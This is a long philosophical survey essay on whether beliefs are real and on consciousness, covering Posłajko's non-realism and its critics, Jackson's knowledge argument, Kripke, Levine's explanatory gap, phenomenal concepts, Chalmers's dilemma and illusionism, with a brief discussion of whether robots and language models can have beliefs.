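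Horowitz also suggests that the academic and the student in the Harvard example may not have the same belief. The academic might believe that the president who took office in 1961 and was assassinated in 1963 excelled at Harvard, and the student only that a president called Kennedy went there. If two people's beliefs matched in this much detail, those beliefs would dispose them to behave in the same way. Posłajko answers that there is no natural place to stop adding detail. He believed that Birmingham is north of Oxford before he visited either city, and he asks whether that belief changed when he visited them, and again as his memories faded. If we say that two people's beliefs differ whenever their behaviour would differ, the claim that beliefs explain behaviour becomes trivial.

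Horowitz thinks that the inner states behind behaviour are real and have a logical structure but no content. He argues that structure alone could explain why people predict one another so well, because a state with the structure "if A, then B" can combine with A to produce B, whatever A and B are about. Posłajko agrees that inner states cause behaviour and that only research can show whether they have such a structure, but he doubts that the structure would match the sentences we use to report beliefs. Horowitz's view is less realist than it sounds, since it is doubtful whether states that are about nothing are thoughts at all.

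### Tendencies and attributions

Philosophers can hold that people truly have beliefs without claiming that beliefs are inner states. On the American philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's dispositional view, to believe something is to have a pattern of tendencies to act, think and feel. Someone who believes that the sea is cold tends to say so, to brace herself before getting in, and to feel surprised if the water is warm. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski explain in their introduction, *Unreal Beliefs*, that Schwitzgebel calls such views superficial because they don't tie belief to any deep fact about how a mind works. Schwitzgebel argues that these patterns are what we care about when we ask what somebody believes. Posłajko agrees that such tendencies can make belief reports true, but thinks that the ordinary concept of belief implies more.

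According to Posłajko, Brice Bantegnie objects that the book makes every dispositional view anti-realist by definition. Bantegnie describes two ways the tendencies that make up a belief could be more than a loose collection. Regularities resembling laws of nature might connect them, and they might share an underlying basis, as the fragility of a glass has a basis in its structure. Posłajko concedes that a view with both features would be plainly realist, that one with only the regularities would fall between realism and anti-realism, and that he had failed to imagine these possibilities. He rejects both views because he sees little evidence that the regularities exist.

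Schwitzgebel applies his view to robots and language models. If believing is a pattern of tendencies, a machine doesn't need anything like a human brain to believe, and he expects people to find it apt to say that robots believe things once their behaviour is complex enough. But the pattern includes feelings, and current AI systems seem to lack the experience that goes with belief. He therefore suggests saying they have "belief*", which includes the behaviour and the inferences without the experience. Posłajko thinks a believer must also have its own motives and plans. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, sometimes argues for its answers and uses them to steer, but only towards aims that somebody else has set. He tentatively denies that it believes anything. He adds that since beliefs have no hidden essence, we should also ask whether calling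 robots believers would serve our social and moral aims.

Interpretivists tie belief to the people who attribute it. On Curry's account in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, roughly, a woman believes the sea is cold if her tendencies fit the model that some actual person uses to understand someone who takes the sea to be cold. That person can still be wrong about her by misjudging her tendencies. But if nobody ever attributed beliefs, there would seem to be none, even if animals hunted and hid just as they do now.

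Mölder's version relies on correct attribution. He says we can tell whether a rock is a boulder by looking at it, but to say what someone believes we have to fit information from several sources into a coherent picture. Posłajko asks whether this makes beliefs a different sort of thing from boulders or only harder to recognise. Nearly everyone in the debate could agree that they are harder to recognise. If Mölder means that beliefs depend on interpretation to exist, he has to explain how. The objection seems fair, because a doctor also has to fit scattered symptoms together to diagnose a rare disease, and the disease doesn't depend on the diagnosis.

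### Money, poison and witches

Posłajko also counts it against beliefs that nobody has explained, in more basic terms such as information or biological function, what makes a mental state be about something, such as the sea. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, replies that money has the same problem, because a banknote's worth depends on what people want and believe. Yet economists use the category of money to make surprising predictions, and Zawidzki thinks this is enough to make money a natural kind. He thinks belief works the same way. Detectives, for instance, can trick a suspect into giving himself away if they know what he does and doesn't believe. If the category of belief didn't help people predict anything, it would be hard to understand why they rely on it so heavily.

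Zawidzki suggests two mechanisms that could make believers predictable even if no part of the brain corresponds to a belief. One is natural selection, which, as Dennett argued, tends to produce creatures that do what makes sense in their situation. The other is social pressure, which teaches people to act in line with what they say. For example, someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus has committed herself to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and other people will hold her to that commitment. On this account, believing something means occupying a social role, as being a mother does, though a smaller one.

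Posłajko accepts that believing something is a social role but thinks the role demands very little. We let people who believe the sea is cold stay out of it or jump in, and we make allowances for weak wills and odd tastes. One of Zawidzki's own examples supports Posłajko. If a man tells us a team will lose and then bets on it to win, we can ask him to explain himself without taking back the claim that he believes it will lose. By contrast, someone who suspects she has Covid and then tests negative has to give up the suspicion. Zawidzki uses this contrast to show that attributing a belief is more than guessing at a cause. But if we can go on attributing a belief to someone whose behaviour conflicts with it, the belief is a weaker guide to what he will do next.

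Posłajko answers the point about prediction differently. He thinks that people predict one another mainly by processes that do not use the concept of belief, and that they put the results into words afterwards. This is plausible for two friends talking face to face, but less so for a detective who has never met the suspect and reads in a file that he thinks the camera was broken. She has only a sentence about his belief to go on, and she may still be able to infer from it where he left his fingerprints.

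Curry argues that we should look at what beliefs do for the people who attribute them. In his example, Alicja says that her friends Jan and Lena think Poland will qualify for the World Cup. If she is right, she can make money by betting on how they will bet, and if she is wrong, she will probably lose money. So her winnings depend on what Jan and Lena really believe, as well as on what she says about them. Accusations of witchcraft had terrible effects, but the accusers alone explain those effects, because there were no witches. Curry compares beliefs to poisons rather than to witches. Poisons have no chemistry in common, but they have real effects, since they all harm living things.

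Posłajko thinks Curry confuses a true attribution with a useful category. Many people are heads of state, although little else follows from that. This is correct, but Curry uses Alicja's bet to argue that she predicts better when she gets the belief right, not only that she spoke truly. The example's weakness is that her prediction is not very surprising. Tending to bet on a team is close to what we mean by expecting it to win, just as controlling a flow is what we mean by being a valve. To meet Posłajko's standard, Curry would have to show that people who share a belief also share something we would not have guessed.

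Curry admits he has no "knockdown proof" and considers it a question for social scientists. Posłajko admits he has not shown that no such generalisations exist, but argues that we should lean towards non-realism until someone finds them. They agree about what would count as evidence, but disagree mostly about what to think until it is found.

### Cheesecake and choler

In *Troubles with the Natural-Kind Approach*, Hensel doubts that we can settle whether beliefs are real by asking whether they form a natural kind. If "belief" names a natural kind, people might be wrong about almost any feature of beliefs, as astronomers once were about the planets. Realists can then abandon each feature as critics refute it. For example, when critics attacked Fodor's claim that beliefs are sentences in the brain, other realists replied that beliefs don't have to be sentences. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum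 argue that a brain may store the belief that Marty loves cheesecake in one place and the belief that Marty hates it in another, so that the person sometimes acts on one and sometimes on the other. They count this as realism about belief, but an eliminativist could equally say that it confirms Churchland's prediction that scientists would leave folk psychology behind.

Hensel's remedy is to return to Churchland's approach and judge beliefs together with the generalisations people make about them. Posłajko prefers to hold realists to two claims, that beliefs have propositions as their contents and that they causally explain actions. If nothing has both features, he says, anti-realism is correct, whatever else people decide to call beliefs. This is a good answer because realists then know in advance what would prove them wrong.

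Hensel's other objection is more serious. On strict accounts of natural kinds, which require sharp boundaries and a single correct classification, science has found hardly any. Biologists alone have more than twenty concepts of a species. On looser accounts, such as those Posłajko uses, a kind is natural if it supports enough good generalisations. But for more than a thousand years doctors classified some people as choleric, and by the standards of the time this gave them many useful predictions. Few people now think they had discovered a real kind. So even if beliefs turned out to support good predictions, that might not make them real.

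Posłajko replies that we can only go by the evidence we have, and that so far nobody has found surprising generalisations about beliefs. This reply answers the worry that we can't tell which categories will prove useful, but not the example of the choleric patients. Still, the objection does little to weaken his position. It mainly removes one way for realists to win the argument, and Hensel remarks that it strengthens Posłajko's case.

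### Whether reasoning well requires beliefs that cause things

Kozak, in *Why Should We Be Realists About Beliefs?*, defends the view that beliefs are causes by asking how rules of reasoning can affect what anyone does. One such rule, *modus tollens*, lets us infer from "if the shop were open, its lights would be on" and "its lights are off" that the shop is shut. Kozak argues that such a rule can change how a person reasons only if she believes it is correct and this belief affects her reasoning. If so, at least some beliefs are causes.

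Posłajko replies that a rule can apply to people who never adopted it. We judge one another's grammar, but few of us ever decided to follow the rules of standard English. It is also unclear how anyone could decide to adopt a logic, since doing so seems to require some logic already. He suggests that people pick up ways of reasoning without intending to, that others criticise them, and that further unintended processes then lead them to reason better. He admits that it might be a serious drawback to deny that people can adopt such rules intentionally.

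This consequence does look hard to accept in some cases. A doctor might read that she has been overestimating how often a positive test means a patient is ill, because she ignores how rare the disease is. The next day she works out the figure correctly. Growing up among people who speak grammatically is a poor model for this change, which happened overnight after she read an argument. Posłajko would have to say that an inner state changed her method but that her believing the argument did not. This again raises Horowitz's question of whether the inner state is the belief.

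### What people mean by "belief"

Posłajko also claims that the ordinary concept of belief is partly mistaken. He thinks we apply it based on what people say and do, and then infer that something stored inside them makes them act. He would keep the concept but drop this inference, so that we would use reports of belief to ask whether people's actions are justified, and no longer to say what caused them.

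Mölder objects that whether beliefs form a natural kind and what people take them to be are separate questions, so there are four possibilities:

| | People take beliefs to be inner causes | People assume very little about beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs form a natural kind | People are right, and realism is true. | There is more to beliefs than people suppose, which is still a form of realism. |
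| Beliefs do not form a natural kind | People are wrong. This is Posłajko's view of the present concept. | People are right. This would be Posłajko's view once they had revised the concept. |

Posłajko suggests that realism requires the concept of belief to match the facts. Mölder points out that by this standard he is a kind of eliminativist now and would become a realist once people had revised the concept, even though beliefs themselves would not have changed. Posłajko replies that he wants to preserve Churchland's idea that people are importantly wrong about their own minds, but accepts that one could deny that beliefs are real without making this further claim.

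Posłajko's main evidence about what people mean is their use of the word "because". "Mary quit smoking because she believes it is bad for her" looks like an ordinary causal explanation. Bantegnie answers that "because" doesn't always introduce a cause. For example, 7 is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it. Posłajko replies that mathematical explanations hold necessarily, whereas Mary might have had the same belief and gone on smoking. He admits that this doesn't prove that people are talking about a cause. In *Beliefs as inner causes* (2018), Curry had already argued that psychologists have no objective grounds for their common assumption that people think of beliefs as causes.

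Annemarie Kalis, another critic, denies that people who talk about Mary like this are claiming anything about the metaphysics of the mind. As Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report, she also draws on research into how speakers of non-Western languages use verbs of believing and how people in different societies explain actions. In some communities, people understand one another while hardly mentioning inner mental states.

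Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism about Beliefs*, cites similar reports of communities whose languages have no explicit words for belief or desire, and whose members get along by paying attention to norms, social roles and bodily cues. She also cites Amanda Woodward's 1998 finding that infants keep track of which object a person repeatedly reaches for. György Gergely and Gergely Csibra hold that by about 12 months infants treat actions as means to an end, and judge how efficient they are, without needing to think about beliefs. According to Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues, infants first attribute motives and accurate information to other people, and in their second year begin to attribute inaccurate information too. Komorowska-Mach argues that even then infants are grasping someone's whole view of a scene, and need not be picking out separate beliefs.

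On her account, language then divides this whole into pieces. When we say that branches break because it is windy, we don't suppose that an object called windiness hits them. Likewise, we talk about beliefs without asking exactly how many a person has about the weather. She accepts that people believe in inner causes of behaviour, and denies only that they think of these causes as separate things called beliefs.

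Posłajko welcomes part of this evidence. If people can coordinate well without supposing that beliefs cause behaviour, their success doesn't prove that such beliefs exist. Kalis suspects that Westerners learned to treat beliefs as inner causes from philosophers and psychologists, but Posłajko speculates that philosophers and psychologists may have learned it from ordinary Westerners. He concedes to Komorowska-Mach that people may not think of beliefs as objects, but maintains that they think of them as standing states, stored in the mind until something activates them.

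Neither body of evidence shows what English speakers mean by "belief". Studies of infants show how people begin to understand one another, but an adult may mean more by the word than any infant could grasp. The anthropological reports show that people can manage with other concepts, but not what our own concept includes. One of Horowitz's thought experiments is more relevant. Suppose scientists announced that they had found the mechanism that produces behaviour, and that it did not include beliefs. Horowitz expects that people who accepted this would still say that they have beliefs. If he is right, the ordinary concept of belief does not require that beliefs cause behaviour, although people may still assume that they do, which researchers could check by asking them.

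### Doing without the word "real"

Much of the disagreement is over the word "real". Mölder accepts almost everything on Posłajko's list of claims about beliefs. Curry agrees with Posłajko that beliefs are not inner states that produce behaviour, and that people who share a belief need not have any deep internal property in common. Whether such beliefs count as real then depends largely on which test from the first section is applied. They pass the test of existence and fail the test of being natural kinds, if Posłajko is right about the evidence. If a person's beliefs are unreal in his sense, it does not follow that she has no beliefs or that her beliefs are false. Posłajko says that his view may appeal only to philosophers with a "perhaps slightly idiosyncratic" outlook.

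Kozak and Posłajko would still disagree about whether the doctor changed her method because of what she believed. Posłajko and Zawidzki would still disagree about how much we learn about a stranger by learning what he believes, but an experiment could help with that. One group of volunteers would get a list of a stranger's beliefs, and another would get an equally long record of his past actions. Both would then predict his choices in new situations, including some with no obvious connection to the listed beliefs. Because the volunteers would never meet him, they could not rely on the wordless skills that Posłajko credits with most of our success at predicting people. If the list helped them predict only the choices obviously connected to those beliefs, that would support Posłajko. If it also helped them predict the others, he would have to call beliefs real by his own standard.

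## Experience, the concept of it, and the brain state

Most philosophers judge whether beliefs are real by looking at what beliefs do. The same approach seems to leave something out when applied to a toothache. A physiologist might find the brain state that infected teeth cause and that makes people go to the dentist. This would explain what a toothache does, but apparently not why it hurts.

The philosopher David Papineau reports Chalmers's account of why memory and learning are easier to explain than the way a toothache feels. On this account, we think of memory and learning as functions from the start, so to explain them we only have to find out what performs those functions. We don't think of the way a toothache feels as a function, so we can't explain it in the same way. Chalmers calls the first sort of problem easy and the second hard.

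In *Materialism and Qualia*, Levine (1983) discusses two examples that raise doubts about whether functional role determines experience. In the first, which comes from Ned Block, the entire nation of China is in the functional state of a person in pain, yet it seems possible that the nation would feel nothing. In the second, two people are functionally alike, but a ripe apple gives one of them the colour experience that a cucumber gives the other. Functionalists can reply that a nation that really met the full description would be in pain, and that intuitions about such a strange case are weak evidence. Intuitions about ordinary experiences of red or pain are harder to dismiss in this way.

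Thinking may have a feel too. Searle (2000), in *Consciousness*, holds that there is something it is like to think that two plus two equals four, and that thinking it in French feels different. If he is right, a functional role might explain what the woman at the water's edge is thinking without explaining how it feels to think it.

### A scientist who has never seen red

In 1982 the Australian philosopher Frank Jackson described Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and studies the world through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision. In the passage that The Information Philosopher's *Frank Jackson* quotes, she finds out exactly which wavelengths from the sky stimulate the retina, and how this leads people to say that the sky is blue. Then she leaves the room and sees something red. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge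 Argument Against Physicalism* gives Jackson's reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If physicalism is true, Mary knows everything about human colour vision before she leaves the room.
2. When she leaves, she learns what it is like to see red.
3. What she learns includes truths that she did not know before.
4. Therefore physicalism is false.

Jackson counted functional roles among the things Mary already knew, so functionalists cannot say that she had overlooked them.

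Lewis would reject the third step and say that Mary, like someone tasting Vegemite for the first time, gains abilities but no information. She certainly gains the ability to imagine red, but she can also think, "So this is what other people were seeing all along", which looks like a belief that could be true or false.

Jackson eventually gave up the argument. *Postscript on Qualia* compares colour experience to motion. If motion in our world is just being in different places at different times, then anyone who knows where a ball is at every moment can work out how it moves. Jackson came to think that the redness of red things could likewise be deduced, in principle, from enough physical facts. If so, Mary could have worked out what red looks like before she left the room. But nobody has shown how she would do it, and the argument was persuasive because it seemed that she couldn't.

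### Why heat is an easier case than pain

Place and Smart defended the identity theory by comparing it to the discovery that lightning is an electrical discharge. *Kripke on Mind Body Identity* (2015) explains that identity theorists assumed identity statements of this kind are true but could have been false. Kripke argued in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) that this assumption was mistaken about lightning and heat as well as about pain.

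It could have been false that Benjamin Franklin was the inventor of bifocals, because someone else might have invented them. But "the inventor of bifocals" is a description that would then have applied to someone else. Kripke thought that "heat" and "pain" are more like names, and keep referring to the same thing when we talk about how the world might have been. If heat is the motion of molecules, there is only one thing with two names, and it could not have existed without itself. The same would be true of pain and the brain state that it supposedly is. Philosophers traditionally use "the firing of C-fibres" as a stand-in for that state, and Kripke admitted that he knew virtually nothing about C-fibres. His argument runs:

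1. If pain is the firing of C-fibres, neither could have existed without the other.
2. It seems that they could have. C-fibres might have fired in someone who felt only a tickle, or nothing.
3. It also seems that heat might not have been the motion of molecules, but we can explain why this seems so. We are really imagining that something else produced the sensation of heat in us, or that moving molecules did not produce it.
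4. We can't explain the impression about pain in this way. Anything that feels exactly like pain is pain, and if C-fibres fire without anyone feeling pain, there is no pain.
5. So unless someone finds another explanation, we have reason to think that pain is not the firing of C-fibres.

Kripke illustrated the contrast by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God only has to make molecules move, and creating animals that feel the heat is a further task. To create pain, it seems that God would have to make C-fibres fire and then also make the creature feel this as pain. But if pain were simply the firing of C-fibres, making them fire would be enough.

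Lewis can resist the first step because he thinks "pain", like "the winning number", refers to whatever fills a certain role. The brain state that is pain could then have existed without being pain, if it had played some other role. Kripke found this absurd, since it would mean that the very pain he was feeling could have existed without being a mental state. We know a toothache by how it feels, which favours Kripke, although Lewis could say that knowing it this way doesn't reveal what makes it a pain.

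Chalmers later used a related argument about zombies, which are imaginary creatures physically identical to us but without experience. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) sets it out in three steps. First, we can conceive of a world with all our physical facts but no experience, in the sense that reasoning alone cannot rule it out. Second, if we can conceive of such a world, it is possible. Third, if it is possible, the physical facts do not guarantee that anyone has experiences, so physicalism is false. Many physicalists accept the first step and reject the second.

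Kripke said that the usual comparisons fail and that this counts heavily against the usual forms of materialism, but he did not claim to have proved that pain is nonphysical.

### The explanatory gap

Levine thought Kripke had noticed something important but drawn too strong a conclusion from it. We can sometimes imagine things that are impossible, so imagining pain without C-fibres doesn't show that pain could exist without them. Levine asked instead what we would understand if we learned that pain is the firing of C-fibres.

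Heat is the motion of molecules, which explains why it makes mercury expand in a thermometer and why hot gases rise. People knew heat by effects like these before the discovery, so once physicists had explained them, nothing was left to explain. The firing of C-fibres could similarly explain how an injury makes someone pull a hand away. But our concept of pain also includes how pain feels, and nothing about C-fibres explains why their firing should feel that way rather than another. Levine called this an explanatory gap.

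Levine considered the reply that some facts have no explanation. As far as he knew, physicists had not derived the strength of gravity from any more basic law, and he was content to accept it as a brute fact. On this reply, we could accept in the same way that C-fibre firing feels like pain. Levine answered that only highly organised physical systems have minds, and that it would be odd for brute facts to appear at that level of organisation. If materialism is true, he argued, we should be able to understand what complex systems do from what their parts do.

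The gap also affects whether we can tell if other creatures feel pain. Suppose we meet aliens with hydraulic nervous systems. When they are injured, their D-valves open and they behave just as we do when we are hurt. They feel no pain if pain is the firing of C-fibres, but they do if pain is either the firing of C-fibres or the opening of D-valves. Both hypotheses fit everything we could observe. If we understood why C-fibre firing hurts, we could check whether the aliens' valves had the features that make it hurt. Levine thought that without such an explanation we could never find out whether the aliens feel pain, even if there were a fact of the matter.

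Levine did not conclude in 1983 that materialism is false, and a missing explanation is weak evidence that two things are distinct. When the man in Frege's example learns that Dr Lauben is Gustav Lauben, he shouldn't ask why they are the same person, and he soon stops wanting to. But people who accept that pain is a brain state usually go on wondering why it feels as it does. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, Levine has increasingly questioned whether physicalists can meet the demand for an explanation. His later work moves towards strong emergentism, the view that experience is a new and basic feature that arises in complex systems.

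### What we leave out when we reduce heat

In *How to study consciousness scientifically*, Searle (1998) gives a reason why the reduction of heat cannot be a model for pain. Before physicists explained heat, people did not clearly separate what happens in a hot stove from how it feels to touch one. Physicists kept the word "heat" for the motion of the molecules and set the sensation aside as an effect on us. They treated colour similarly, defining it by how surfaces scatter light and leaving out how it looks.

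We could redefine "pain" this way too, as the brain process that causes the feeling. But we would still have the feeling, and we would need a new word for it, because the feeling was what we wanted to explain. Heat can differ from how it seems, but Searle says that for a conscious state the appearance is the reality. We can still be wrong about our experiences on this view. A man who feels pain in an amputated foot is wrong about where the trouble is, but he is still in pain.

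Searle does not think this makes experience nonphysical. On his view, neurons cause consciousness, which is a feature of the whole brain, as solidity is a feature of a table whose molecules vibrate in a lattice. He says the only reason we can't reduce consciousness as we reduced heat is how we choose to define words. *Searle on consciousness and dualism* objects that he reaches this conclusion by trivialising what philosophers mean by "reduction".

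The comparison with solidity also seems to assume that there is no explanatory gap. If we know how the molecules in a table hold together, we can see why a hand doesn't pass through it. We can't yet see why any activity of neurons should hurt. Searle expects that a good enough theory would show us, just as understanding the heart lets us see that its contractions must push blood through the arteries. He may be right, but pumping blood is a function, so the example doesn't show that we could explain something that isn't a function.

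### Two concepts of one state

Many physicalists accept that there is a gap but think it lies between our concepts. Tye reports in *A Theory of Phenomenal Concepts* that physicalists widely agree this is the way to defend their view. Philosophers call this defence the phenomenal concept strategy.

Suppose a dentist has never had a toothache but has a concept of it from textbooks and from treating patients. Then one of her own teeth becomes infected, and she gains a second concept, called a phenomenal concept, which she applies by attending to how the tooth feels. According to physicalists, both concepts refer to the same state.

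Philosophers disagree about how phenomenal concepts work. *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap* (Chalmers 2006) traces the phenomenal concept strategy to a 1990 paper by Brian Loar, who thought we use these concepts to recognise something as "one of those". A hiker can recognise a certain kind of cactus this way without knowing any botany, while a botanist can have a theoretical concept of the same kind. The hiker recognises the cactus by how it looks, which is a further property of the cactus, but Loar held that we recognise pain by the pain itself. If Loar is right, we don't need a further, nonphysical property to pick out pain, which would answer the objection that Smart found hardest.

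In 2002 Papineau compared phenomenal concepts to quotation marks. Someone who writes that "sea" has three letters uses the word itself to refer to it. Similarly, a person could think "the experience: ___" and fill the gap with the experience or an imagined copy of it. Critics objected that Mary can truly think that she is neither having that experience now nor imagining it. In *Phenomenal and Perceptual Concepts*, Papineau accepts this and revises his account so that a person can use such a concept without having or imagining the experience at the time, though he still holds that using it normally involves some version of the experience. On Balog's similar view, when a woman attends to her pain and thinks about it, the pain is literally part of her thought, and this is why the thought is about pain.

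In Jackson's argument, Mary has a textbook concept of the experience of red before she sees the colour, but no phenomenal concept of it, because people normally get such a concept only by having the experience. When she sees red, she learns something in the sense that she can think of a familiar state in a new way. Similarly, a man who already knew that Dr Lauben had a wound learns something when he finds out that Gustav Lauben has one, though both names refer to the same person. So the second and third steps of Jackson's argument may be true, but the truth Mary learns is about a physical state that she already knew under another description.

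The strategy explains Levine's gap by the lack of connections between phenomenal and physical concepts. We ordinarily think of heat in terms of what it does, so facts about molecules can show that molecules do those things. A phenomenal concept isn't tied to what the feeling does. As *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* puts it, however much the dentist knows about nerves, she can always think that all of it might be true without *this* feeling being present. We can conceive of zombies for the same reason. On this account, the gap would exist even if pain were just a brain state.

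Papineau answers Kripke by arguing that "pain is the firing of C-fibres" strikes us as false, not as something true that could have been false. People who believe that Cicero and Tully were two different Romans also think that Cicero could have existed without Tully. We can explain this by their mistake about how many people there were, without supposing that they are confused about what is possible. In the same way, Papineau thinks, most of us can't help feeling that pain and brain activity are two things. He says he feels this himself, although he is convinced that it is wrong.

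He explains the feeling by how phenomenal concepts work. Thinking about pain by imagining it involves something a little like pain, whereas thinking about neurons doesn't hurt. A description of neurons leaves out the pain only in the sense that reading it doesn't cause any, but this difference can tempt us to conclude that the description is of something other than pain. Thinking about measles doesn't cause measles either, and nobody infers that the thought must be about something else.

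This explains well why dualism might seem true even if it were false. But it may not capture everything behind Kripke's argument, because people can imagine pain vividly while looking at a brain scan and still not see why the activity it shows should hurt.

### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers argues that no version of the strategy can work, whatever phenomenal concepts turn out to be like. He lets P stand for the complete physical truth about the world, and C for the claim that people's concepts have the special features that the strategy relies on. E describes our epistemic situation, meaning what we believe about our experiences, whether those beliefs are true, and whether we know them to be. The strategy needs P to explain C, and C to explain E. The argument goes:

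1. Either we can conceive of P without C, or we can't.
2. If we can, then P does not explain C. We can conceive of a creature that is physically just like us but lacks the special concepts, so there is a gap between the brain and these concepts, just as there was between the brain and experience.
3. If we can't, then any zombie we conceive of has the special concepts, because it is physically just like us.
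4. But the zombie does not share our epistemic situation.
5. So if we can't conceive of P without C, having the special concepts is not enough to explain our epistemic situation.
6. Therefore either physics does not explain the concepts, or the concepts do not explain our situation.

Chalmers needs only the claim that we can conceive of zombies, which supporters of the strategy usually accept. He does not assume that zombies are possible. He also allows these supporters to describe the special concepts without mentioning experience, because otherwise zombies would lack the concepts by definition and the second step would be too easy.

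To support the fourth and most important step, Chalmers imagines Mary's zombie twin leaving an identical room. Zombie Mary can now sort red things from green ones, and perhaps she can think "I am in this state now". But seeing red isn't like anything for her, so she learns nothing comparable to what Mary learns. He also imagines two zombies arguing, one saying that they are conscious only in the sense that they function in certain ways, and the other insisting that they are conscious in some further sense. The first would be right in the zombie world, but the second would be right in ours.

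Papineau's comparison with quotation marks illustrates the dilemma. Suppose an engineer builds a system that can insert one of its own internal states into a representation of the form "that state: ___". She would expect the system to know that it is in *that* state, but not what the state is like. If she replaced the state with a different one that did the same job, the system would not detect the change. This version is physical enough, but it does not explain what Mary learns. We could say instead that the inserted state is an experience, and that having it reveals what it is like. That would explain what Mary learns, but it assumes what physicalists have to explain.

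### Whether physicalists can escape it

One response is that Mary learns very little. A person with a complete history of the universe might still not know what time it is now, and nobody concludes that "now" refers to an extra time that physicists have missed. John Perry and others think that phenomenal concepts work somewhat like "now". Mary would then learn only that she is in *this* state, and Zombie Mary could learn the same. Chalmers replies that Mary's ignorance, unlike ignorance of what time it is now, does not depend on the thinker's own position. Other scientists with all the physical facts could also fail to know what seeing a tomato is like for Mary, whatever their own location or state. This reply seems right, because Mary learns something about the experience, not only that she is having it.

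Papineau accepts both sides of the dilemma and argues that neither is a problem. Because a phenomenal concept involves an experience, we can think about the concept in two ways. If we think of the experience by how it feels, we can conceive of a physical duplicate who lacks the concept. This opens a new gap, which Papineau explains in the same way as the old one. Chalmers objects that such explanations are circular or never end unless they rest on something physical. Papineau replies that he is happy to keep giving the same explanation for as long as Chalmers keeps raising new gaps.

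Repeating an explanation does no harm if it was good the first time, so the other side of the dilemma matters more. If we think of the concepts in purely physical or functional terms, zombies have them too. Papineau points out that Zombie Mary would also have to leave her room to get her new concept, and that zombie philosophers would also feel that mind and brain are distinct. His whole explanation of our situation would therefore apply to them. But if experience is physical, zombies are impossible, and when we conceive of one as lacking what we have, we misrepresent a creature that would in fact be conscious. Physicalists therefore don't have to explain a difference between us and zombies.

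Papineau's answer is harder to accept when he turns to creatures that might really be possible. Suppose some beings work exactly as we do but are made of silicon, and for this reason have no experiences. Papineau doubts this but allows it for the sake of argument. Their concepts would refer to their own silicon states. He says that they would be related to these states just as we are to our experiences, and that their philosophers could fairly complain that we lack something they have. Chalmers objects that when we imagine a being without experience, we imagine an inner life much poorer than ours, not one that is equally rich but different. Papineau has to say that a person in agony knows the agony no more intimately than such a being knows a state that feels like nothing.

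Luis Alejandro Murillo-Lara objects to the fourth step on different grounds. He thinks zombies can't share our epistemic situation because they lack a kind of mental state that we have, and not for the reason Chalmers gives. If a creature must have all our psychological attributes to be in our situation, then comparing ourselves with zombies does not test whether the special concepts explain that situation. This would weaken Chalmers's argument, but physicalists would still need to explain how a physical brain comes to have the state that zombies lack.

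Physicalists could also deny that an explanation has to rule out every conceivable alternative. Block and Robert Stalnaker argue that even the facts about water do not follow from facts about particles by reasoning alone, yet chemists explain water well enough. Chalmers disagrees about water. He adds that if physicalists are entitled to this lower standard, they can use it to dismiss the original gap without needing phenomenal concepts to explain it.

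Balog argues that the dilemma gives no reason to reject the strategy beyond those in the original arguments against physicalism. She thinks reasoning alone can't settle the dispute, because physicalists can consistently explain why we conceive of zombies while their opponents consistently believe that zombies are possible. Chalmers argues elsewhere that physicalism is false, but he intends his dilemma to show only that phenomenal concepts give physicalists no support. Someone who already has good reasons to identify pain with a brain state could still use phenomenal concepts to describe how we think about pain.

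The strategy seems properly used to show how physicalists could expect the gap. It does not give anyone a reason to be a physicalist. For that, physicalists have to rely on arguments like Smart's appeal to simplicity, or the argument that experiences must be physical to affect what people do.

### Physical, or more than physical

If physicalists are right, a man's toothache is a physical state of his brain, and it is still real and still hurts. When his dentist describes the nerves and the man describes the throbbing, they are talking about the same thing, and both descriptions are literally true.

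Philosophers who accept the conclusions of Jackson's or Chalmers's arguments think that the toothache is real and also more than physical. Few of them believe in souls. Most are property dualists, who hold that the brain is a physical thing with both physical properties, such as the firing rates of its neurons, and non-physical ones, such as the painfulness of some of its states. On this view, any laws linking the two are an addition to physics, and a complete physical description of the man would neither mention nor imply that he was in pain. Searle (2012), in *Why I am not a property dualist*, rejects this view, though he agrees that we cannot reduce experience as we reduced heat. He holds that experiences are features of the brain itself, not something over and above it.

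The main difficulty for property dualists is Kim's exclusion argument, which seems to leave the extra property of hurting with no effects. Jackson accepted this in his 1982 paper "Epiphenomenal Qualia", whose title roughly means felt qualities that have no physical effects. On this view, when Mary first sees a tomato and says "So that's what red is like", the way red looks to her doesn't cause her to say it. She would have said the same words if she had been a zombie. It is awkward for an argument about what Mary learns from her experience to imply that the experience affects nothing she says about it. Physicalists avoid this problem because they hold that the experience is one of the physical causes of what she says, but they lack an intelligible explanation of why that cause feels like anything.

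Both sides therefore have to accept something they can't explain. Levine thought a materialist could escape the problem completely only by denying or explaining away the intuition that experiences have a felt quality that physical accounts leave out. He expected few materialists to be willing to do this.

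## Whether experience is an illusion

Illusionists deny that experiences have the felt quality they seem to have, a step Levine expected few materialists to take. Frankish (2016), in *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness*, introduces the view by comparing consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move objects by thought. If people seemed to have this power, scientists could accept it and revise physics, accept it and explain it by known forces such as electromagnetism, or treat it as a trick and try to find out how it was done. Dualists treat felt qualities in the first way, most physicalists in the second, and illusionists in the third.

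### What illusionists deny

Philosophers call felt qualities phenomenal properties. They are supposed to make a toothache feel as it does, whatever else the toothache causes. Frankish thinks nothing has them. But he accepts that a man with toothache is in a real state, which the infection causes, which the man can detect in himself, and which keeps him awake and makes him miserable. Frankish denies only that this state has a felt quality.

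On his account, the toothache has some physical property, probably a complicated one, that usually leads people to represent it as having a felt quality. He calls such properties quasi-phenomenal. They aren't faint or partial felt qualities, just as the real technique a conjuror uses to seem to saw a woman in half isn't a mild form of sawing.

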